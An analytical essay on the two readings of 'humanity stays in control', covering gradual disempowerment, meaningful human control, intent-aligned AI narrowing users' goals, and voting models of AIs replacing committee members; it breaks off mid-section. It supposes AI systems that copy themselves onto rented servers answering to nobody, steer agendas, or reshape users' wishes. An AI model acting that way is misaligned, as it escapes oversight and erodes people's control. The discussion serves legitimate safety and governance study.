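# "Humanity stays in control": distributive and collective readings in debates about AI risk

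## Gradual disempowerment and the two readings of a claim about humanity

"Humanity stays in control" sums up what many people want from the development of artificial intelligence (AI). It can mean either that each person directs some AI or that human beings together steer what happens to their civilization.

Suppose every adult on Earth has an AI assistant that faithfully does what its owner asks, such as investing her savings, arguing with her insurer and writing to her member of parliament. Suppose also that AI systems do nearly all the work, that governments live on taxes from the companies running those systems, and that prices, laws and the size of armies keep changing in ways most people dislike, however they vote. Every adult would then control an AI, but people together would not control the world they live in.

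A distributive claim is about each member of a group, and a collective claim is about the members taken together. In the imagined world, "humanity stays in control" is true if read distributively and false if read collectively. We could know that everybody has a loyal assistant without knowing whether anybody can change the size of the armies.

The difference between the two readings matters because of the risk of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. This could happen without any AI seizing power or anyone losing control of their own assistant.

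### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning later accepted a version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, as a position paper, a type of paper that defends a view and need not report an experiment.

Writers on catastrophic AI risk had mostly worried about people misusing AI, or about an AI with its own goals abruptly seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues describe how a similar outcome could come about without any person or AI planning it. They claim that economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to do so. They take no stand on whether these systems are just.

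"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why societal systems have served human interests so far. People influence these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. The systems also need people. A company that sells coffee needs farmers, drivers and baristas, and by paying them it helps to create customers who can afford coffee. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gives it a reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. The paper suggests that this need probably has more influence than voting does, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

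AI could remove the need for human labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. In such an economy, people mostly produce things for other people. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, workers have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. Workers' explicit means of influence also weaken, because a strike has little force against an employer who can replace the strikers with software.

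The closest precedent for states is the rentier state, whose government gets more of its revenue from oil or similar sources than from taxes. Such governments can be more independent of their citizens, and an automated economy could put many governments in that position. Automated police and armies would also remove an old check on rulers, because even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security forces, and people can refuse orders.

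Culture fits the pattern more loosely. Ideologies and customs have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on, so the ones that ruined their followers tended to disappear along with them. Ideas that AI systems produce, select and pass among themselves would not face that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice all this and stop it, partly because of competition. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that forgoes AI in its army or its economy falls behind its rivals. Those with influence in one system can also use it to gain influence in others, as the tobacco industry did when it used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Some of the obvious remedies move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens can buy things again, but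 they become dependent on the government just as it stops needing them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder, relative form, people stay rich by present standards while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to get food, energy and land because AI-driven industries outbid them. The relative form makes it hard to judge from daily life whether humanity is in control, since living standards could rise throughout.

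The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on mechanisms and historical analogies rather than measurements of the process itself, and it assumes that AI will be able to replace people across nearly all cognitive work. The rentier analogy is also limited, because an oil state that can ignore many of its taxpayers still needs human soldiers and officials. It therefore illustrates only a partial loss of dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that would provide firmer evidence, including AI's own share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Still, each step in the argument is plausible on its own, and none requires an AI system to disobey people.

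### Why an obedient AI is not enough

Much technical safety research aims at obedience, or something close to it. The person or organization an AI acts for is its principal. An AI has intent alignment if it is trying to do what its principal wants. When there is one AI and one principal, researchers also call this single-single alignment. The assistants in the imagined world above are aligned in this sense.

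Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly, to mean how well any system, including an economy or a government, satisfies what humans want. They can therefore describe a case in which every AI is aligned but the economy is not. For example, a haulage company tells its AI to cut costs, and the AI replaces the dispatchers. A month later, a rival does the same to avoid losing its contracts. The dispatchers' town collects less tax and its shops close. The finance ministry, advised by its own obedient AI, notices that revenue now comes from a few data centre operators and starts writing laws with them in mind. Each AI did what its principal asked, but the result is a government that can do without its citizens, which no principal asked for.

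For this reason, "Gradual Disempowerment" holds that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient. Even if every system does what its designer intends, their combined effect remains an open question. The paper does not argue that intent alignment is useless, and a world of disobedient AI systems would presumably be worse. It also refers specifically to designers, who are not the only people an AI might serve. An AI that faithfully serves the company that built it may give the customer very little control over anything.

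A natural response is to give everyone an AI representative, meaning an AI aligned to one person that advises, negotiates or acts for that person. Kulveit and colleagues propose developing such "AI delegates" as one remedy, since a delegate could pursue a person's interests as fast as other AI systems work. More optimistic writers rely on the idea much more. If everyone had a good representative, the distributive reading of "humanity stays in control" would be true almost by definition. This leaves open whether the collective reading would also be true.

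### "Each" and "together"

"The students lifted the piano" probably means that they lifted it together and that none of them could have lifted it alone. But people cannot sneeze jointly, so "the students sneezed" is true because each student sneezed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) defines a predicate as distributive when its meaning alone guarantees that it holds of some things if and only if it holds of each of them. "Is on the table" is distributive, because some apples are on the table exactly when each apple is. Predicates that are not distributive are collective. "Form a circle" is collective, because children can form a circle without each child forming one. McKay (2006) gives other examples, such as "are fifty in number" and "surround a building", which can be true of a group of people without being true of any one of them.

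Many ordinary phrases have both a distributive and a collective reading. Nouwen's example in *Plurality*, "Bob, Carl and Dirk carried a piano up the stairs", is true if the three men carried one piano up together, and also true if each of them carried one up alone. Adding "each" before the verb leaves only the distributive reading, while adding "together" makes a listener more likely to choose the collective one.

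Champollion, in *Distributivity, collectivity, and cumulativity*, turns the first of these into a test that compares a sentence made of "three people" and a predicate with the same sentence after "each" is added. If both sentences are acceptable and each entails the other, the predicate is distributive. "Sleep" and "take a breath" pass. "Build a raft" fails because three people who built a raft may have built just one between them. "Meet" fails because "three people each met" is not an acceptable sentence.

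"Control AI" behaves like "build a raft". Three people may control an AI because each has her own, or because the three sit on a committee that runs one. Write H for all human beings and C for being in control. The distributive reading is then

∀x ∈ H: C(x)

or in words, for every x in H, x is in control. The collective reading is

C(H)

that is, H is in control. The formula for the distributive reading makes a separate claim about each of several billion people. The formula for the collective reading makes a single claim about all of them at once, and no list of claims about individuals appears in it.

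What H stands for in that single claim is an old puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Plural Quantification* include an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, who considered the sentence that Siemens and Halske built the first major telegraph network and suggested that "Siemens and Halske" designates a compound object. The linguist Godehard Link later worked out a structure for such objects, which he called sums. As Nouwen explains it, three people b, c and d yield seven things to talk about: the three individuals, the three pairs and the trio. A property can belong to the trio and to none of the other six. Other logicians do without compound objects and let a predicate apply to several people directly. The debate about AI can stay neutral between these accounts, because asking whether people jointly steer anything doesn't require believing that they form a compound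 object.

The single letter C does hide something, though. Control is always control over something, and in arguments about AI the object tends to change when the subject does. What each person is supposed to control is an AI, a. What humanity is supposed to control is a shared outcome, o, such as the direction of the economy. Spelled out, the two claims are

∀x ∈ H ∃a: C(x, a)

and

C(H, o).

Someone who moves from one to the other has gone from individuals to the group and also from assistants to economies.

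Linguists disagree about whether sentences like these are ambiguous or merely leave the matter open. Champollion reports an example used to argue that they leave it open. A mobster tells an underling to make sure "those guys" don't win a car in this week's lottery. The underling has failed if the guys win one jointly or if one of them wins one alone, so the order seems to cover both cases. An eye-tracking study supports the other side. In sentences such as "Sam and Maria carried one suitcase each at the airport", readers slowed down and looked back more when "each" came late than when "together" did, as if they had already settled on a reading that was not distributive and had to revise it. Several experiments with sentences like "they built a raft" also found that most adults prefer a reading with only one raft.

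The parallel with rafts and suitcases is only a loose one, but it suggests how a misunderstanding could start. A writer may say "people will stay in control" and mean that each person will control their own AI assistant, while her readers take her to mean that people will jointly stay in control.

### What the word "humanity" conceals

A listener can apply the test to "the students" but not directly to "humanity", because "humanity each controls an AI" is not English. She first has to replace the noun with "human beings", and few people do. Champollion excludes nouns like "committee" from his test because "every committee gathered" is fine, although "every girl gathered" is not. "Humanity" is not quite a noun of that type (nobody speaks of "a humanity of women", as one might of a committee of women), but it causes a similar problem. It is grammatically singular, so a claim about billions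 of people looks like a claim about one agent.

It also has readings that are neither about each person nor about everyone jointly. "Man landed on the moon in 1969" is true, although almost nobody went. Pelletier (2005), in *Generics*, explains that the first individual who fits the predicate makes such a sentence true, and speakers then project the property onto the whole kind. They do so only when the deed seems important enough. Sergey Bubka was the first person to pole-vault six metres, in Paris in 1985, yet "man pole-vaulted 6 meters in 1985" does not sound true.

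Liebesman and Sterken (2021), in *Generics and the metaphysics of kinds*, distinguish claims about a kind from generalizations about its members by inserting "typically". "Typically, bicycles have two wheels" means nearly the same as "bicycles have two wheels". "Typically, bicycles were invented in the 19th century" makes no sense, because the claim is about the invention of the kind, not of individual bicycles. "Typically, man landed on the moon" fails in the same way.

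Control of AI surely counts as important enough. If the heads of three companies could direct every powerful AI, a speaker could say "humanity controls AI" and mean that our species does and the machines do not. On this some-people reading, "humans are in control" is true if any humans are, however few. A dictatorship would satisfy this reading, which is much weaker than either of the other two.

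Switching from "humanity" to "humans" helps less than one might hope, because plural generalizations tolerate exceptions, sometimes many. Pelletier's examples include "lions have manes", which is true although only males have them, and "Frenchmen eat horsemeat", which can be true even if only a very small percentage of Frenchmen eat it. So "humans control AI systems" might pass as true in a world where most humans control none.

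The cumulative reading is easier to miss. On this reading, the members of a group complete a task between them, in whatever shares. For example, "Six frogs swallowed twelve ladybirds" means that each frog swallowed at least one ladybird and that they swallowed twelve in total. It does not mean that each frog swallowed twelve or that the frogs swallowed any ladybird jointly. Applied to AI, the cumulative reading is that every person directs at least one AI and every AI is directed by at least one person. The second half adds to the distributive reading by ruling out AI systems that answer to nobody.

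Giving every AI a human principal would not be enough for collective control. If the companies' AI systems in the imagined world had human principals too, every AI would be covered, but the armies would still grow. Their size depends on what many governments do in response to one another, and none of the principals directs that. An arms race is therefore not simply a sum of individual acts, as the swallowing of the twelve ladybirds is.

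Context can also pick out groups between the individual and the whole. When a shop assistant says "the shoes cost $75", customers understand her to mean each pair, not each shoe or the whole stock. Similarly, a diplomat might take "humanity stays in control" to mean that each nation controls its own AI systems. This distributive claim about nations leaves open who is in control inside each nation and whether the nations jointly control anything.

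A claim may be true of humanity collectively without implying that humanity is in control. For example, humanity is changing the climate, though no single person is, but it would be odd to say that humanity is steering it. Champollion describes a stronger sort of collective claim with the example "the Marines invaded Grenada". Even if many individual marines had landed on the island without authorization, the sentence would have been false, because it requires the Marines to act and take responsibility as an organization. Controlling something means being able to set goals and reliably reach them, so a claim of control is much more like the claim about the invasion than the one about the climate. The Marines have a chain of command for this, but it is less obvious what humanity has.

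### Composition and division

A person can wrongly infer the collective reading from the distributive one, or the reverse, and each error is a different fallacy. The fallacy of composition is to infer that a whole has a property merely because its parts have it. For example, each driver on a motorway can choose her own speed, but it does not follow that the drivers together can choose how fast the traffic moves. Many inferences from parts to wholes are sound, such as inferring that a wall is red because every brick in it is red, but they depend on a further fact about how the parts make up the whole. That fact is so obvious for colour that nobody states it, but it is not obvious for control.

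Ordinary grammar makes it easy to slip from the distributive reading to the collective one without noticing. Nouwen points out that if Bob carried a piano up the stairs, and Carl carried a piano up the stairs, then "Bob and Carl carried a piano up the stairs" is true. By the same rule, if each person controls an AI, then "people control AI" is true. The mistake is to treat that sentence as established in its collective sense and draw conclusions about wages or wars from it.

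The fallacy of division is the reverse, inferring that the parts have a property merely because the whole has it. Champollion's example is the killing of the outlaws Bonnie and Clyde by a posse. If the police officers killed Bonnie and Clyde, it follows that the officers killed Bonnie, but not that Sheriff Jordan, who was one of the officers, killed Bonnie and Clyde. The verb distributes over the victims but not over the killers, so anyone reasoning from the sentence has to check its subject and object separately.

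The same care applies to good news about AI. Suppose that accountable governments agreed on limits to the use of AI in armies and workplaces, enforced them, and revised them when their citizens objected. Human beings together would then be steering much of what AI does to the world, even though a farmer with no phone signal would not be directing any AI.

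## The claim that every person directs an AI

The distributive claim that every person directs an AI is false if taken literally, because newborn babies and farmers with no phone signal don't direct one. Anyone who makes the claim seriously must mean something like "every adult who wants an AI". That restriction is easy to add, but it is harder to settle whether the claim is about every person or about every AI, and how much a person has to achieve before she counts as directing one.

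### People with AIs and AIs with people

Let H be all human beings, as before, let A be all the AI systems in use, and let C(x, a) mean that person x directs AI a. At least three statements can pass for "humans direct AI" in conversation:

- Every person has an AI: ∀x ∈ H ∃a ∈ A: C(x, a)
- Every AI has a person: ∀a ∈ A ∃x ∈ H: C(x, a)
- Some people have AIs: ∃x ∈ H ∃a ∈ A: C(x, a)

Only "every person has an AI" is the distributive reading, while "some people have AIs" is the some-people reading.

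The claim that every person directs an AI neither implies nor follows from the claim that every AI is directed by a person. If one billionaire directed every AI in the world, every AI would be directed by a person, but the other eight billion people would direct none. Now suppose instead that everyone has a loyal assistant, but a few thousand other AI systems have copied themselves onto rented servers and answer to nobody. Then every person directs an AI, but some AIs have no one directing them. Each claim implies that some people direct AIs (as long as there are any people and any AIs), but that weaker claim implies neither of them. A report that the staff of a few companies still control their systems is therefore no evidence that anyone else directs an AI.

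Even when "every person has an AI" is true, it may matter little. Eight billion people could each have a loyal assistant while eighty billion other AI systems set wages, price insurance and guard borders for firms and states. The claim requires only that each person have an AI, however many other systems exist and whatever that AI can do, so an assistant that books dental appointments satisfies it as well as one that runs a port.

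Even if every person directs an AI, there may be AIs that no individual directs. A large firm's AI, for example, may follow a policy that no single employee chose or could change.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have worked out in some detail what it takes for people to control a machine, but they have mostly asked whether each AI is controlled by some person, rather than whether each person controls an AI. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and many governments demanded that human beings, not computers, stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and answer for them. These campaigners and governments had no detailed theory of what this required, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

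A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. One image classifier learned to separate wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by checking for snow in the background, so its correct answers did not depend on the animals themselves. In the same way, an assistant that books its owner's favourite train only because the railway pays a commission matches her preference by accident.

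The other condition, tracing, is that the outcome leads back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and appreciates her responsibility for it.

Neither condition mentions every person. The only explicit restriction Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place on whose reasons count is that they be human. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of, for example, its designers or legislators. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the account to scientific research and likewise interprets the conditions as having to hold for only some of the people involved.

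The billionaire with all the AIs might therefore meet the two conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Excluding him on the grounds that everyone's reasons are relevant when an AI runs everyone's economy would require a view about who ought to have power, which the two conditions do not include. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the original framework leaves open which reasons of which people a system should track. Later writers have not settled on the conditions themselves either. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found no consistent view of which conditions are essential, though tracking and tracing both came up often.

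This doesn't make it a bad standard for missiles. It is meant to ensure that somebody answers for what a missile does, which doesn't require everybody to have a missile.

### How much directing is enough?

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) ask what a person can get done. They too understand control as setting goals and reliably reaching them, but they count only goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, which excludes tomorrow's sunrise. They remark that a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry even after a great harvest. Similarly, a person can have an obedient AI and still lack something else they need to reach their goals.

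They add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so "directs an AI" can describe different degrees of control. A tenant facing a rent increase, for example, has the lowest grade, obedience, if she tells her AI to write an objection and it does. She has a higher grade if she succeeds in her own affairs, here by keeping the flat at a rent she can afford. At the highest grade, she has a real share in collective outcomes, so that what she wants makes some difference to rent law or to how many flats the city builds. She can have that share without getting her way, just as a voter who loses a fair election has still had a share in the decision.

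All of these grades are distributive, because one can ask of each tenant separately whether she has reached them. But they differ greatly, and a writer who shows that every person's AI obeys her has not shown anything about the law on rents.

Intent alignment secures all or most of an AI's obedience, but an AI that tries to do what its user wants can still fail. An intent-aligned AI will usually improve a tenant's chances of keeping her flat, but her landlord may have one too, probably a better one, and hers gives her no say over the law.

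The value of intent alignment also depends on how much we include in "what its principal wants". Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on the action at hand, from distal ones, such as a person's plans and values. A self-driving car can brake, merge and yield exactly when its passenger would want, yet fail to serve her plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Their main example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It could follow every instruction about drafts and meetings and still damage her relations with colleagues. She loses the benefit of having the secretary if she reviews each message, but she may learn of the damage too late if she reviews only general patterns.

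Their remedy is for her to write down in advance her rules, her values and when the AI should consult her, then inspect what it did and revise what she wrote. That seems a sensible way for someone to direct an AI that works much faster than she does. But it also requires a good deal of her, and a claim about every person covers people who will never write such a document.

Even if an AI perfectly understood the person it acts for, her wishes would sometimes not settle what it should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, likens tracking, a system's responsiveness to human reasons, to the alignment problem and points out that a person's reasons, once weighed, may not favour a single option. A tenant facing a rent increase might fight it or move closer to her mother, and nothing she cares about may make one choice better than the other. If her AI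 picks for her, she hasn't directed that choice, even though the AI hasn't disobeyed her.

### Someone who approves everything

A man clicks "yes" on every proposal his AI makes about his savings. Is he directing it?

A person's clicks don't show that he is directing an AI. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, since someone in the loop may merely press a button by reflex when a light goes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists reasons why this happens to operators of automated weapons: they have too little time, they see only part of the situation, and people tend to accept passively what a machine offers them. Kozlovski adds that naming someone as responsible achieves nothing unless that person has the training to intervene and the system makes it possible.

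Firms have the same trouble. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea held a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, using a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly produced. Chin and colleagues cite reports that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process and that some signed without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

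Still, the man with the savings may direct something. Perhaps his AI buys safe bonds because he hates risk, and would have bought shares if he had liked it. Its choices then depend on his reasons, although his clicks make no difference. People can have real control at a distance. A shepherd doesn't command each sheep, as Chin and colleagues say, but with a good dog he controls the flock.

But they also require that a person be able to reset her goals, and this seems to me the right place to look.

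Suppose he comes to want something else. He directs the AI if he would notice that it was still buying bonds and could make it stop. If he wouldn't notice, the AI may look after him very well, but he directs it no more than a small child directs a good guardian. The ability to notice and step in can also fade with disuse. Chin and colleagues cite trials in which people who lost an AI assistant then solved fewer problems than people who had never had one.

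### A loyal AI and nothing else

A migrant worker with an excellent AI, no property and no vote has an AI that obeys him but no formal say in shared outcomes. He has partial control over his own affairs. The AI can find him a free clinic or contest a deduction from his wages, and these are real gains. But Chin and colleagues point out that whether someone can attain a goal in social and economic life depends on who he is and what resources he has. The AI changes only some of this. They also observe that an increase in one party's control can reduce another's, as when a government uses AI to restrict what its citizens can do. An employer could similarly use AI against the worker.

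His AI may also depend on a supplier. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. They warn that a failure at one supplier could hit many firms at once. If personal assistants ran on equally few suppliers, one failure could suddenly leave a large part of humanity without its AIs.

As the worker's case shows, a man who has learned to want very little might be fully in control of his life under their definition, because it counts only plausibly attainable goals. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, define agency more strictly, as having several valuable goals to choose from and the means to reach the one chosen. A definition of success in one's own affairs needs some condition like this, because otherwise people could succeed simply by giving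 up goals.

### Wishes that the AI has shaped

The hardest case is a woman whose AI does everything she wants, but who wants those things because of the AI. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process that led to it was their own. Brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and even strong nudging can keep that condition from being met. The woman may be unable to tell whether her wants are her own. Chin and colleagues note that a drift in someone's goals can feel to that person like a change in what they authentically prefer.

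Mitelut and colleagues argue that intent alignment does not protect her and may even make matters worse. On their definition, an intent-aligned AI picks the action a that maximizes

E(H(a), I)

where I is what the person intends, H(a) is the value she would put on the action, and E is the AI's estimate of how acceptable she would find it. Nothing in this formula penalizes a change in I. An AI could score well by finding better ways to give her what she wants, or by making her wants simpler and easier to predict. They expect advanced systems to drift towards the latter because it is easier. Their proposed remedy is to add a separate term that values the goals still open to her and to other people, and penalizes actions that shrink them.

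Simulations illustrate the danger. In one, a simulated person chooses at random among four options. One option always yields 1 unit, and the others yield 4, 10 or 100 units with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 1% respectively, so all four are worth the same on average. An AI watches 10,000 choices and keeps a running estimate of each option's value. Over ten such runs, it rated the options best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although only luck made any of them look better than the others.

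Another simulation left the AI out and let random outside influences change how much the person valued each of the four options. She kept choosing all four about equally often. A second version added an AI that recommended whichever option it judged most valuable and, in doing so, slightly raised that option's value to her. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random influences. Over 10,000 steps, her choices narrowed to a single option.

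Rough arithmetic helps explain how so small a nudge could win. Ten thousand equal pushes in random directions mostly cancel, typically leaving a net movement of about 100 pushes, the square root of 10,000. Ten thousand nudges of 1/200 the size, all in one direction, add up to 50 full-size pushes. The AI also recommends whichever option is leading, which extends that option's lead.

An AI that saw only the person's initial values and never updated them still narrowed her choices, but by less. A hard limit on how far the AI could move an option's value preserved her choices much better, a result that Mitelut and colleagues call trivial.

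These are toy models with no human subjects, and the researchers built the AI's influence on values into them. The simulations show what a small, steady influence could do if it existed, but not that an intent-aligned AI would have such an influence, let alone learn to seek one. It is also unclear how much the simulated person lost, because the four options started out equally good and she collected more total reward once the AI had narrowed her choices. If the options were breakfasts, she would not obviously have lost control by settling on fewer of them. The result would be more worrying if they were careers or political parties.

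One could also reply that an AI which narrows a person's options against her wishes is not really intent-aligned, because most people want to keep their options open. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that protecting agency has to be a separate, primary goal, since people often don't notice they are losing agency and so won't object. Their answer is partly persuasive, but they concede that they haven't shown how to build an AI that pursues this extra goal faithfully, and that calculating everyone's future agency perfectly may be intractable. As a rough substitute, they suggest checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

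The distributive claim therefore needs a condition on where people's wishes come from. One candidate is that a person would not reject the way her wishes came about if she learned of it. This is more plausible than requiring that an AI never change anyone's mind, since good advisers change minds too. It allows honest argument and rules out nudges that work only while hidden, but it may not rule out the slow narrowing in the simulations. The simulated AI was always truthful, and a real person in that position might look back over ten thousand honest recommendations and find nothing to object to.

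## The claim that humanity as a whole steers its future

Imagine that most of the world's armies shrank by half over ten years, and someone said that humanity was in control of this. She could mean at least four things:

- Single agent: humanity formed the goal of having smaller armies and pursued it, much as a company pursues a goal.
- Joint power: people could settle the size of armies together if they agreed.
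- Satisfied wants: people wanted smaller armies and got them.
- Equal shares: everyone had an equal part in controlling the size of armies.

Each of these can be taken for the collective reading of "humanity stays in control", but one can easily be true without another. If the armies shrank only because soldiers became too expensive, people got what they wanted without steering anything. If five presidents agreed on the cuts among themselves, a few people had the power to settle the matter and nearly everyone else had no part in it.

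### Humanity as a single agent

Chin and colleagues define control as setting and reaching goals, and they allow groups as well as individuals to be in control, even groups without a boss. One of their examples is Nicolas Bourbaki, the name under which a collective of mathematicians began publishing in the 1930s. The collective set out to rewrite modern mathematics rigorously, and its members met regularly to criticize every draft.

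Humanity is harder to fit to Chin and colleagues' definition. They say it has "no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed, and that its goals emerge as billions of people argue with, persuade and imitate one another. But a goal that merely emerges is not one that anybody has set. For example, traffic converges on the centre of town every morning because individual drivers have goals, though the traffic as a whole has none.

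They also point to occasions when humanity came closer to setting goals explicitly, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Governments adopted these on behalf of their people, so humanity set the goals only indirectly. Control also requires reaching goals as well as adopting them.

The ozone layer is a better example because it includes both halves. Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the layer. Governments agreed to limit these chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later strengthened the treaty. The bans took effect, and the layer is gradually recovering. Chin and colleagues describe this as a working control loop for humanity: people sensed a problem, decided what to do and intervened. The case suggests that humanity has had some control, which counts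 against an objection they also mention, that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it.

To control ozone depletion, it was enough for many governments to make an agreement and keep it. Humanity didn't have to be a single agent, and people didn't need equal shares in the decision. Most people's only part in it was to live under a government that signed. Ozone depletion was also probably an easier problem than AI, because industry could replace CFCs with other chemicals and armies didn't depend on CFC products such as hairspray. The attempts in 2026 to slow AI development concern a technology that companies and states want much more than they wanted CFCs.

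Treating humanity as one agent raises a further difficulty, because an agent normally has a will. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the will of a large group is indeterminate. People have many conflicting aims, and there is no fact about what they want together that is independent of some procedure for finding out. Polls, elections and AI-written summaries of public opinion can only give what Revel and Pénigaud call reasonable representations of the group's will.

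The procedures differ in ways that affect the answer. In an ordinary poll, a sample of people choose from a fixed set of answers. On Pol.is, an online platform for public consultation, participants write their own statements and vote on one another's, and the software searches for statements endorsed by people who otherwise disagree. The poll might show a country split over a tax while the platform identifies a compromise that both sides can accept, and neither result is simply "what the country wants".

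Bourbaki had a procedure that its members accepted, so it could say what its goal was. Humanity has no such procedure for most questions, which counts against the claim that it acts as a single agent. But people can control an outcome together without being a single agent, as the ozone case shows.

### What people could settle together

Joint power does not require a common will. It depends on what people could bring about if they agreed.

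Taken literally, the claim that humanity as a whole steers its future is too easy to satisfy. If all eight billion people agreed to switch off every AI system, they could presumably do it, at least for now. But they won't agree, and a power that nobody can organize is of little use. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard. It defines collective self-governance as both the capacity to decide together how to govern a community and the ongoing act of doing so, where the community can be anything from a village to human societies at large.

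Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer a way to measure the capacity. Their model, which they developed at the American research organization RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach decisions. It describes a group by its decisive coalitions, the sets of members who can settle the group's choice if they agree. In the usual notation, a coalition D is decisive for option x over option y if

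(x ≻ᵢ y for every i ∈ D) ⇒ x ≻ y

or in words, if the group prefers x to y whenever every member of D does. A decisive coalition is minimal if no member can be dropped.

Consider a committee of five people that decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a question, and any two cannot, so the minimal coalitions are the groups of three. There are ten of them:

5! / (3! × 2!) = 10.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, which is even in the committee because each member belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions. The second is the size of the minimal coalitions, which is three here. The third is their composition, or how many humans and how many AIs they contain. At the start, all their members are human.

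Now let AIs replace the members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Humans lose one of the five seats at each step, but their joint power declines less evenly. After two replacements, they still hold three seats but can settle a question without an AI's vote only if all three agree. After the third, they can't do so at all, and the three AIs can settle every question among themselves. Someone who watched only for an all-AI majority would notice no change during the first two steps.

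This is a good argument for tracking composition over time, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend. They also recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions when the stakes are high. The wording of such requirements matters a lot. In the committee, requiring at least one human in every coalition would allow two AI members, but requiring a human majority in every coalition would allow only one, because with two AIs, three of the ten coalitions consist of both AIs and a single human.

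The table doesn't show who tends to vote with whom, so it would be the same whether the two AIs voted alike or independently. If they always vote alike, they need just one human to join them. If each human then voted by tossing a coin, the AIs would be on the winning side seven times in eight. Two AIs that voted independently would have less influence. AIs might well vote alike, since Chin and colleagues warn that institutions are handing decisions to a few similar models with overlapping training data and the same blind spots.

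### Three ways to lose joint power

Replacing the members one by one combines two of the ways Moon and Boudreaux say AI can erode human agency: human disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part in decisions, and AI enfranchisement, in which AIs gain decision-making power.

Either can happen without the other. Suppose software prepares the committee's papers so well that two of the five members retire and nobody replaces them. Any two of the remaining three can now settle a question, so power has passed to fewer people, although every coalition is still entirely human. Suppose instead that all five people stay and two AIs join them. A majority is then four of seven, and only five of the 35 possible groups of four are all human, although no human has lost a seat.

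The remaining route is agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but shapes the options that reach the humans who do. Suppose the five members must decide what to build on an empty plot. From best to worst, two of them rank the options clinic, school, park. Another two rank them school, park, clinic, and the fifth ranks them park, clinic, school.

In pairwise votes, the clinic beats the school by three to two, the school beats the park by four to one, and the park beats the clinic by three to two. The result therefore depends on the order of voting, so an AI that schedules the votes can choose any of the three outcomes, even though it has no vote and conceals nothing. The clinic wins if the school faces the park first and the winner then faces the clinic. The park wins if the first vote is between the clinic and the school, and the school wins if the first vote is between the park and the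 clinic.

All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, so counting them would not reveal the scheduler's influence. That influence is limited, because if three members all thought the clinic was best, it would win whatever order the scheduler chose.

An AI that decides which options appear at all is more powerful, since it could leave out even a clinic that everybody wanted. The model can represent this AI as an extra member whose consent every decision requires. The ten minimal coalitions then each consist of three humans and the AI, so humans alone cannot reach a decision. But someone has to notice what the AI is leaving out before they can count it as a member.

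### Faithful representatives and unanimous committees

Maria, one of the five members, sends an AI representative to the meetings, and it votes exactly as she would. If we count the AI as the member, the number of all-human coalitions falls from ten to four. If all five members do the same, the number falls to zero. In both cases, the committee still makes the same decisions.

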